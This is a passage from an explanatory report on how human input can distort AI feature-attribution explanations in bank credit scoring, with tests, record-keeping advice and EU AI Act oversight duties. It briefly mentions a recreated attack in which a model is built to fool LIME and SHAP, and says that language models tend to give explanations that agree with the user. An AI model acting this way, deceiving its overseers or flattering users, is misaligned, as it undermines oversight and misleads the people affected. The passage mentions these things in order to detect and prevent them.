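Kim and colleagues also use "confirmation bias", but they mean the tendency to believe the model's prediction. Most of their participants were not bird experts and could not see the species names, so they had little prior opinion for an explanation to confirm. Their confidence was also almost unrelated to how well the heatmap covered the object in the image. Explanations therefore persuade people only partly because they match what people already think.

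Both studies give the bank reason not to ask officers whether they like an adjusted explanation. An officer who ranks missed payments first will probably approve of a list that puts them at the top, because the tool followed her instructions. It is a bad sign if she approves of such lists as often when the estimate is wrong as when it is right.

### Anchoring

Critique-based input is at risk of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen.

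Suppose the officer would give the postcode 0 if nobody had shown her a figure. She sees +15 and moves only 60% of the way towards 0, so she enters +6. If the bank had used the alternative baseline that gives the postcode +20, she would have entered +8. The opinion the bank records therefore depends on its choice of baseline, even when the officer's own view stays the same.

The effect grows when the tool combines her answer with the raw score. An equal average of +15 and +6 is 10.5, but it would have been 7.5 if she had answered first. The machine's score counts for 70% of the result, rather than the half an equal average implies, because part of her answer came from the machine.

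Anchoring keeps an officer's adjusted score closer to the raw one, which can accidentally make an explanation more faithful. But it also makes the adjusted score a less accurate record of what the officer thinks. A bank that collects mild corrections from 50 officers might conclude that they broadly agree with the model, when the corrections may be mild only because all 50 started from the model's scores.

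Lai and colleagues raised this risk, but their experiments can't show how large it is, because the critique and open-ended groups also differed in how much input they gave. A clearer test would be to give two groups different starting scores for the same applicant. If each group's answers shifted toward the scores it saw, the bank would know that the answers partly repeated its own scores.

### Unrepresentative panels

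Lai and colleagues also warned that a panel may not represent the people who read its explanations. This can happen when the bank chooses whom to invite, or later, when someone cleans the data.

The drawing task by Yang and colleagues shows how much difference excluding participants can make. They asked 160 people to outline the object named by each image's true label, then excluded 95 of them. They removed people whose drawings were too far from the average, recalculated the average, and repeated this until nobody was over the limit. Pilot tests had suggested that attentive people marked similar regions, so the researchers treated large differences as a sign of carelessness. For the other labels, which were usually wrong, the same rule removed only 8 of 80 people.

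Carelessness is a reasonable explanation when people disagree about the outline of a toaster, but loan officers can have good reasons to disagree about how important a postcode is. Suppose eight officers rank it last, with a weight of 0.0625, and two who have seen many defaults in one area rank it first, with a weight of 0.521. The average weight is 0.154. A rule that drops outliers would probably remove the two officers with local knowledge, which would lower the average to 0.0625 and make the panel look unanimous.

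In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the human explanations that researchers use as a standard. People who label hate speech can interpret the same post differently because of their backgrounds and values, so researchers who use a single reference explanation treat all but one of these interpretations as errors. Expertise also matters, since a patient may find technical language in a diagnosis convincing where a doctor would recognise a mistake.

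An explanation may reflect panel bias if one group of readers accepts it and another keeps correcting it in the same way. For example, if officers from one branch repeatedly move the postcode back up the list, the bank should check whether the panel included anyone from that branch.

### Attribution methods that disagree

Someone can also shape an explanation without editing any scores, by choosing the attribution method. Different methods can give different scores even for the bank's simple model.

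Suppose each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit. The postcode adds 1 point for each percentage point of the area's default rate, missed payments add 5 points each, the debt ratio adds 0.4 points per percentage point, and income subtracts 0.3 points per $1,000. The applicant has a local default rate of 25% (the average is 10%), three missed payments (average one), a debt ratio of 50% (average 30%) and an income of $60,000 (average $50,000).

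| Feature | Vanilla Gradient | Gradient times Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | 25 | +15 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 20 | +8 |
| Income | −0.3 | −18 | −3 |

Vanilla Gradient measures how much the estimate changes when a feature rises by one unit. Gradient times Input multiplies that figure by the applicant's value for the feature, and SHAP multiplies it by the difference between her value and the average. Missed payments rank first in one column, last in another and second in the third.

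All these numbers are correct, because each method measures something different. But a bank that wanted to play down the postcode could publish the first column under the heading "most important features". Few applicants would know to ask about the units, which partly determine the order in that column because one missed payment is a much bigger step than one percentage point of a default rate.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all said that they couldn't compare the sizes of scores from different methods, so they looked at the top features,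 their order and their signs.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several models and four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods usually disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler logistic regression models.

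For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring large segments. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed on the tabular data, but they are closely related and could easily share errors. A bank could present several similar methods as independent support for the explanation it prefers.

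People can choose a convenient method without meaning to deceive anyone. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations selected because the two disagreed with each other. Participants said which one they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another 23% concerned the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. In 32% of cases, people chose the explanation that better matched their intuition.

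Choosing an explanation by intuition can hide the same features that masking does. One participant noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which might indicate biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong would miss this sign of possible bias.

According to the paper's introduction, 86% of the study's participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements. That figure covers only the 14 who said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, so it represents 12 people. It still suggests that many practitioners lack a settled procedure, so a manager can't easily tell an honest choice of method from a convenient one.

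### Choosing a method by weighted criteria

Even a formal procedure for choosing an explanation method can depend on the user's judgment. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a tool that first narrows a list of 113 explanation methods to those suited to the user's data and model. The user then supplies each method's results on criteria such as fidelity, speed and trustworthiness, and rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 10. She can also compare the criteria in pairs or let the tool calculate weights from the data. Ten decision formulas rank the methods, and a Borda count merges the rankings.

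This is open to inspection, which makes it better than picking a favourite method. But the weights can still decide the winner. Suppose Method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for agreement with officers, and Method B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of $w$ on faithfulness and $1-w$ on agreement, a simple weighted sum gives

$$A=0.4+0.5w,\qquad B=0.9-0.4w$$

Method A wins only if $w$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the bank rates faithfulness 8 and agreement 6, $w$ is about 57% and A wins. If it rates both 7, $w$ is 50% and B wins. In either case, the methods' scores are the same, nobody has lied, and the bank can show auditors a documented procedure.

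The tool includes a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the ranking with different weights to see whether the winner changes. In the first example, which compared LIME, SHAP and GradCAM on images that might contain hate speech, LIME came first in 98.5% of the tests. But the criteria were how understandable, useful, trustworthy, informative and satisfying 70 people aged 18 to 22 found the explanations. All five measure opinion, so the bank could not find out which method was most faithful by changing the weights.

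The test is also narrower than it sounds because, as the paper describes it, each run adds the same number to every weight and then rescales them to add up to 1. This makes the weights more equal but keeps them in the same order. For example, adding 0.4 to weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and then rescaling gives 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Equal weights wouldn't change. A bank that used the tool should also test raising one weight at a time, and should set a minimum for faithfulness that no popularity score can offset.

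### Searching for a desired explanation

The participants in the studies by Krishna and colleagues had no reason to mislead anyone. Someone who does have a reason can keep trying different attribution methods, baselines and groupings of features, all of which change the result, until an explanation looks right.

With six methods, two baselines and three ways of grouping features, the bank could produce 36 explanations of the same prediction. Suppose each has a 5% chance of leaving the postcode out of the top three. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so is

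$$1-0.95^{36}\approx 0.84$$

Explanations from related settings tend to be similar, so the real probability would be lower. The calculation still shows why a single explanation means little if the reader doesn't know how many others the bank tried. An honest analyst can create the same problem by changing the settings whenever the result seems odd and stopping when it looks sensible.

The bank can go further and change the model itself. It can search a Rashomon set, a group of about equally accurate models, for one whose explanations look better, or it can build a model that fools LIME and SHAP, as in the attack that Rawal and colleagues recreated. Fixing the explanation method and its settings in advance would not prevent either of these.

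A search is hard to detect from the explanation alone. The clearest sign is a choice that nobody can justify without mentioning the result, such as a baseline that the bank uses for only one applicant.

### The dispute over plausibility

These distortions all make an explanation agree better with someone's expectations. Researchers disagree about whether that is ever a proper aim.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. People explain things to teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade, among other reasons. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation, while a reader who wants to understand an AI system has no interest in being persuaded that it was right. Rewarding the system for being convincing therefore conflicts with the reader's goal. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference this makes when the system is wrong to the difference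 between an innocent error and a deliberate lie. They would show readers how the model reached its decision and let them judge whether the reasons were good.

Lai and colleagues are more willing to adapt explanations to help readers find the few scores they need. Their tool kept the rejected words readable. Over-reliance also fell in one of their comparisons, which would be hard to explain if fitting an explanation to people's views always deceived them.

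Jacovi and Goldberg also accept selection, so the two positions overlap. They propose that a model first decide on the full case. A tool then selects evidence and checks that the model would make the same decision from that evidence alone. The selected evidence is not presented as a complete list of what the model used.

In the loan example, suppose the bank refuses applicants with an estimate of 40% or more. The officer wants to give missed payments and debt ratio as the reasons. With those two at the applicant's values and the other features at their averages, the estimate is 20 + 10 + 8 = 38%. The bank would have approved the loan, so her explanation fails the check. Postcode and missed payments together give 45%, so an explanation citing those two passes.

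If the bank's limit were 35%, the officer's two reasons would also pass the check, even though the postcode still contributed half of the 30 points. The check can miss masking because it tests only whether the listed reasons are enough to produce the decision, not whether they are the main ones.

How an explanation is presented therefore matters a great deal. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection seems decisive when a bank presents an adjusted explanation as the model's reasons and the reader can't see the raw scores. Lai and colleagues' approach is defensible when the adjustment only directs the reader's attention and the reader can check the raw scores.

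When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can be hard to check because there may be no original scores to compare it with. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such explanations are highly plausible but that their faithfulness is questionable. One reason is that language models tend to produce text that agrees with the user, so a user's beliefs can shape the explanation even if she doesn't fill in a form. They cite 2026 studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

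Herrewijnen and colleagues still see a use for them, as arguments for people to weigh. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. A plausible argument can be useful there even if it doesn't describe how the model works, because the doctor can check it against the patient's symptoms. But Herrewijnen and colleagues, whose paper is an opinion piece, insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also warn that a language model asked to put attribution scores into plain words may leave some out or invent causes, so the bank would have to compare the text with the raw scores.

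Keeping the original explanation visible is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely glance at an explanation, and an officer who only glances won't compare two columns of scores. A refused applicant usually sees only the bank's notice. If it lists missed payments and debt ratio because the bank's officers find those reasons sensible, she may spend months reducing her debts without learning that her postcode counted for more.

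## Testing and recording an adjusted explanation

Busy officers and refused applicants are unlikely to check an adjusted explanation, so someone else has to check it before the bank relies on it. This reviewer must be able to run the model and should not be the person who supplied the input.

Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers proposing explanation methods, one in three of which evaluated its explanations anecdotally. The reviewer can be more systematic:

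1. Save the raw scores, along with the method, baseline and other settings that produced them.
2. Compare them with the adjusted scores.
3. Remove features and check whether the model's estimate moves as each explanation implies.
4. Vary the human weights or prior, and include a run with no human input.
5. Plant a feature with a known effect in a copy of the model, and check whether the adjusted explanation still shows it.
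6. Record the input, the changes and the test results.

The reviewer should choose the settings and decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

### Comparing the two sets of scores

If the human input entered before the tool calculated its scores, the reviewer has to run the tool again without that input. Using the same random seed for both runs keeps sampling noise from adding to the differences between them.

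In the loan example, multiplying the raw scores by the officer's weights left all four signs unchanged and kept four of the six pairs of features in the same order. These figures sound reassuring, so the reviewer should also report the largest single change, the fall in the postcode's score from +15 to +3.6.

The raw scores change when the model changes, unlike the fixed rankings that Rawal and colleagues criticise as a standard. The scores can still be wrong, so the reviewer also has to test both explanations against the model.

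### Removing features

To remove a feature in the loan example, the reviewer sets it to its average value and reruns the application.

| Feature removed | New estimate | Change explained by the feature | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 35% | +15 | +15 | +3.6 |
| Missed payments | 40% | +10 | +10 | +19.8 |
| Debt ratio | 42% | +8 | +8 | +8.3 |
| Income | 53% | −3 | −3 | −1.7 |

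The raw scores match the model exactly. The adjusted ones are off by an average of 5.7 points, and the postcode's is the worst.

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, without putting any back. If the highest-scoring features are the ones that raised the estimate most, the estimate should fall quickly.

| Features removed | Raw order | Adjusted order |
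|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 40% |
| Two | 25% | 32% |
| Three | 17% | 17% |
| Four | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 24.25% | 27.25% |

The raw order removes the postcode first, while the adjusted order removes it third. After three removals, both orders have removed the same features, so the whole difference comes from the first two rows. The lower mean favours the raw order because it shows that the estimate fell sooner.

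For an additive model, the mean follows directly from the order. If $f_0$ is the original estimate, $M$ is the number of features and $\phi_{(k)}$ is the raw score of the $k$th feature removed, then

$$\text{mean}=f_0-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(M-k+1)\,\phi_{(k)}$$

The first feature removed affects all four readings, and the last affects only one. The mean is therefore lowest when features are removed in order of their true contributions, from the most positive to the most negative. The average over all 24 orders is 31.25%, so the adjusted order does better than the average order even though it puts the main feature third. A reviewer who compared it only with random orders might accept it.

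An insertion test instead starts from an average applicant, at 20%, and restores this applicant's values one at a time. The raw order gives 35%, 45%, 53% and 50%, a mean of 45.75%, and the adjusted order gives 30%, 38%, 53% and 50%, a mean of 42.75%. A higher mean is better in this test, so the raw order performs better.

Tools score these tests differently. CafGa, the text-segmenting tool by Boyle and colleagues, shows users both curves, partly to counter confirmation bias. It plots the *change* in the prediction, so a large area under the curve is good for deletion and a small one is good for insertion. On that scale, the loan example's deletion means are 25.75 points for the raw order and 22.75 for the adjusted one.

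Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead measure how much less certain the model becomes as features are removed. This would be an odd measure for this applicant, because an estimate of 50% is already as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be. The record therefore needs both the score and the formula used to calculate it.

### What removal tests can miss

Deletion and insertion tests check the order of the scores but not their size. An explanation that gave the postcode +12, missed payments +11, debt ratio +10 and income −3 would get the same deletion mean as the raw scores. Removing one feature at a time would show that the sizes are wrong.

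Removing one feature at a time is a weaker test when features interact. In the model that adds 30 points only when three features occur together, SHAP gives each feature +10, but removing any one of them takes away all 30. The results differ because SHAP divides the shared credit and a single removal doesn't, so the mismatch isn't an error in SHAP. For such models, the reviewer should also remove features in pairs and larger groups, and compare the errors of the adjusted and raw scores.

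Removing a feature can also create applicants who don't exist. Someone with this applicant's branch and an average postcode may be very rare, and the model's answer for her may be a poor guide to how it treats real files. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare several ways to fill in a missing feature. A fixed value, such as the average, is quick to use, but the result depends heavily on which value the reviewer chooses. Values drawn from other applicants are realistic on their own but may not fit the rest of the file. Estimating the missing value from the known features keeps the file realistic but is difficult when there are many features.

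With correlated features, these choices give different answers. In the example with the nearest branch, each extra point on the branch's default rate goes with 0.8 points on the postcode's. The applicant's postcode has a rate of 25%, and the overall average is 10%. Her branch is 10 points above average, so the best guess for her postcode's rate based on the branch is 18%. Filling in 18% lowers the estimate from 50% to 43%, while filling in the average lowers it to 35%. Only the drop to 35% shows how the model responds when the postcode's rate alone changes to average. The drop to 43% shows how much the postcode adds to the information already in the branch's rate.

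A removal test can also be circular. Rawal and colleagues point out that a test that alters the inputs in the same way as SHAP or LIME can reproduce that method exactly, and will then give it a perfect score. The reviewer should therefore fill in removed features in at least one way that the attribution tool did not.

Removal tests are least reliable when someone has built the model to defeat them. When Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack on LIME and SHAP, one removal test, which altered the feature an explanation ranked as most important, scored a false explanation above the correct one in three of ten cases. Another, which altered the supposedly unimportant features, failed in seven. In one case using German credit data, the first test gave the explanation that named the decoy a higher score (0.148) than the correct one (0.032). AXE, their test that uses only real cases, is a useful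 second check.

Passing every test would show only that an explanation is faithful. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, standard measures of explanation quality poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt.

### Varying the human weights

The officer supplied only a ranking, and a formula turned it into weights. The reviewer can try the other common formulas and see what changes.

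| Weights | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human input | +10 | +8 | +15 | −3 |
| Rank-order centroid | +19.8 | +8.3 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Rank sum | +16.4 | +9.9 | +6.2 | −2.5 |
| Rank reciprocal | +17.9 | +7.2 | +6.7 | −1.8 |

All three formulas rank missed payments first and the postcode third, but the postcode's score depends on which formula the bank chose. The score nearly doubles between the second row and the last.

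The reviewer can also draw weights at random from all those that fit the officer's ranking. If every set is equally likely, debt ratio scores higher than the postcode in about 88% of draws. This result is false of the model, even though it looks robust. Every set of weights includes the same objection to the postcode, so varying the weights can't show that the objection lowered the postcode's score. The reviewer can see that from the row with no human input.

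The bank can also show how strongly its conclusion depends on the officer by gradually increasing her influence, from equal weights at 0% to her full centroid weights at 100%. The postcode drops out of first place at about 23% and out of second at about 59%.

With a tool such as BayLIME, the reviewer would vary the strength of the prior instead. In the small-sample example, where the officer's prior for the postcode is zero, the postcode scores 5 with the prior at full strength, 7.5 at half strength and 15 with no prior.

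### Planting a feature

A planted feature gives the reviewer a known answer to check the explanation against. The feature should be one that nobody would expect to matter, because human input is most likely to hide features like that.

Suppose the reviewer makes a copy of the bank's model that adds 20 percentage points to its estimate whenever an application's reference number ends in 7. One in ten reference numbers ends in 7, so the average estimate rises from 20% to 22%. If the example applicant's number ends in 7, her estimate rises to 70% and the reference number's raw score is +18, the highest of the five.

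The officer now ranks all five features and naturally puts the reference number last. With centroid weights, the explanation becomes:

| Feature | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | +18 | +4.2 |
| Postcode | +15 | +7.9 |
| Missed payments | +10 | +26.7 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | +12.0 |
| Income | −3 | −2.7 |
| Total | +48 | +48 |

The adjusted explanation fails because the reference number, which raised the estimate most, has dropped to fourth place. If the officer had never ranked the reference number and the tool gave unranked features a weight of zero, the reference number would have disappeared from the explanation. A display that greyed it out but kept its +18 readable would pass.

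The reviewer should leave the other features in the model. If the reference number were the only feature with any effect, every other raw score would be zero. Rescaling would then restore the reference number's full score, however small its weight, and the tool would pass regardless. The test also needs a control, which is a copy of the model where the reference number has no effect. If the tool highlights the reference number there too, it is not detecting the number's effect.

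In their tests, Rawal and colleagues also knew which feature drove each model. But they wrote the competing explanations themselves to test whether quality measures could identify the right one, so their results don't show how often human input hides a planted feature.

An easier check is to apply the officer's weights to a different model. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should bring out differences between models that reach similar predictions in different ways. Model B is as accurate as the current model, but its postcode adds only 2 points. After the same weighting, its scores are +16.8 for missed payments, +6.2 for debt ratio, +0.3 for postcode and −1.3 for income. The current model's adjusted scores rank the features in the same order, although postcode supplies 15 of its 30 points and only 2 of Model B's 22. When very different models produce such similar lists, the lists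 mostly reflect the officer's weights.

The reviewer can also test the officers by planting a few cases in their practice files. If officers who see raw scores question the reference number and those who see adjusted scores don't, the adjustment has made oversight worse.

### What to record

The log that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues kept for each case review is a good starting point. It contained details about the analyst, the decision and her confidence in it, timestamps, the case's features, the model's prediction and the type of explanation shown. An adjusted explanation needs more, because someone has to be able to reverse the adjustment. An entry for the loan example might look like this:

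| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the input | Loan officer, with her staff number and experience |
| When | Date and time, before or after her decision |
| Question she answered | Which features matter most for assessing this applicant's risk? |
| Input as she gave it | Missed payments, debt ratio, income, postcode |
| Her reason | Postcodes should not count |
| Had she seen the raw scores? | Yes, with the average applicant as the baseline |
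| Where it applies | This application only |
| How the tool used it | Centroid weights, multiplied by the raw scores and rescaled to 30 |
| What changed | Postcode from +15 to +3.6, and the other scores in full |
| Did the model change? | No: same version, and the estimate is still 50% |
| Test results | Postcode removal 15 points, adjusted score 3.6; deletion means 24.25% and 27.25% |

The tool should store the officer's ranking as well as the weights, since a later reviewer may want to use another formula. It should also record her reason for the ranking and whether she had seen the raw scores, which may have influenced her. A reason such as "Postcodes should not count" is an objection to the model, so it should go to the people who can retrain it.

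Dix and colleagues recommend version control for both models and their explanations. They distinguish feedback that changes the system's immediate response from feedback that later becomes training data. The same ranking could do both, so the record should link each entry to any later model trained on it and to the results of the checks after retraining. New entries should never overwrite old ones. The tool should also save discarded explanations, because they show whether the bank kept trying settings until it liked the result.

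### Who should see the record

The officer deciding on an application and any colleague who takes over the file need the raw scores, the adjusted scores and a short note of who changed them. They shouldn't have to request the full record to learn that the postcode's score was once +15.

Reviewers, auditors and regulators should see the whole record, including failed tests. Developers need the objections and the model versions, but usually not the officers' names. If managers use the record to rate officers, the officers may start giving safe answers, so the bank should decide in advance how it will use the record and tell the officers.

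The applicant should receive reasons based on what the model used. If the bank gives her an adjusted explanation, she should also be able to get the original, though she doesn't need to know which officer ranked her postcode last.

Dix and colleagues also ask who will control and curate the information people supply. If the attribution tool belongs to an outside company, the contract should let the bank export the whole record and show it to an auditor.

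### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The article then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

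- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 requires the bank, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

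These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

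A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that keeps an old model could therefore stay outside the rules for some time. If it later retrained the model without the postcode, it would need legal advice on whether that was a significant change.

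The Omnibus also affects one of the reviewer's harder tests, whether the postcode acts as a stand-in for race, because the bank may need data on applicants' race to run it. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

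Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what helps overseers interpret the output. It doesn't require attribution scores, deletion tests, planted features or a record of who ranked the postcode last, and a bank that had all of these would not automatically comply. Still, an officer who reads +3.6 for a feature that moves the estimate by 15 points is not interpreting the output correctly. A bank that kept the raw scores and test results could show that it looked for this problem and what it did about it.
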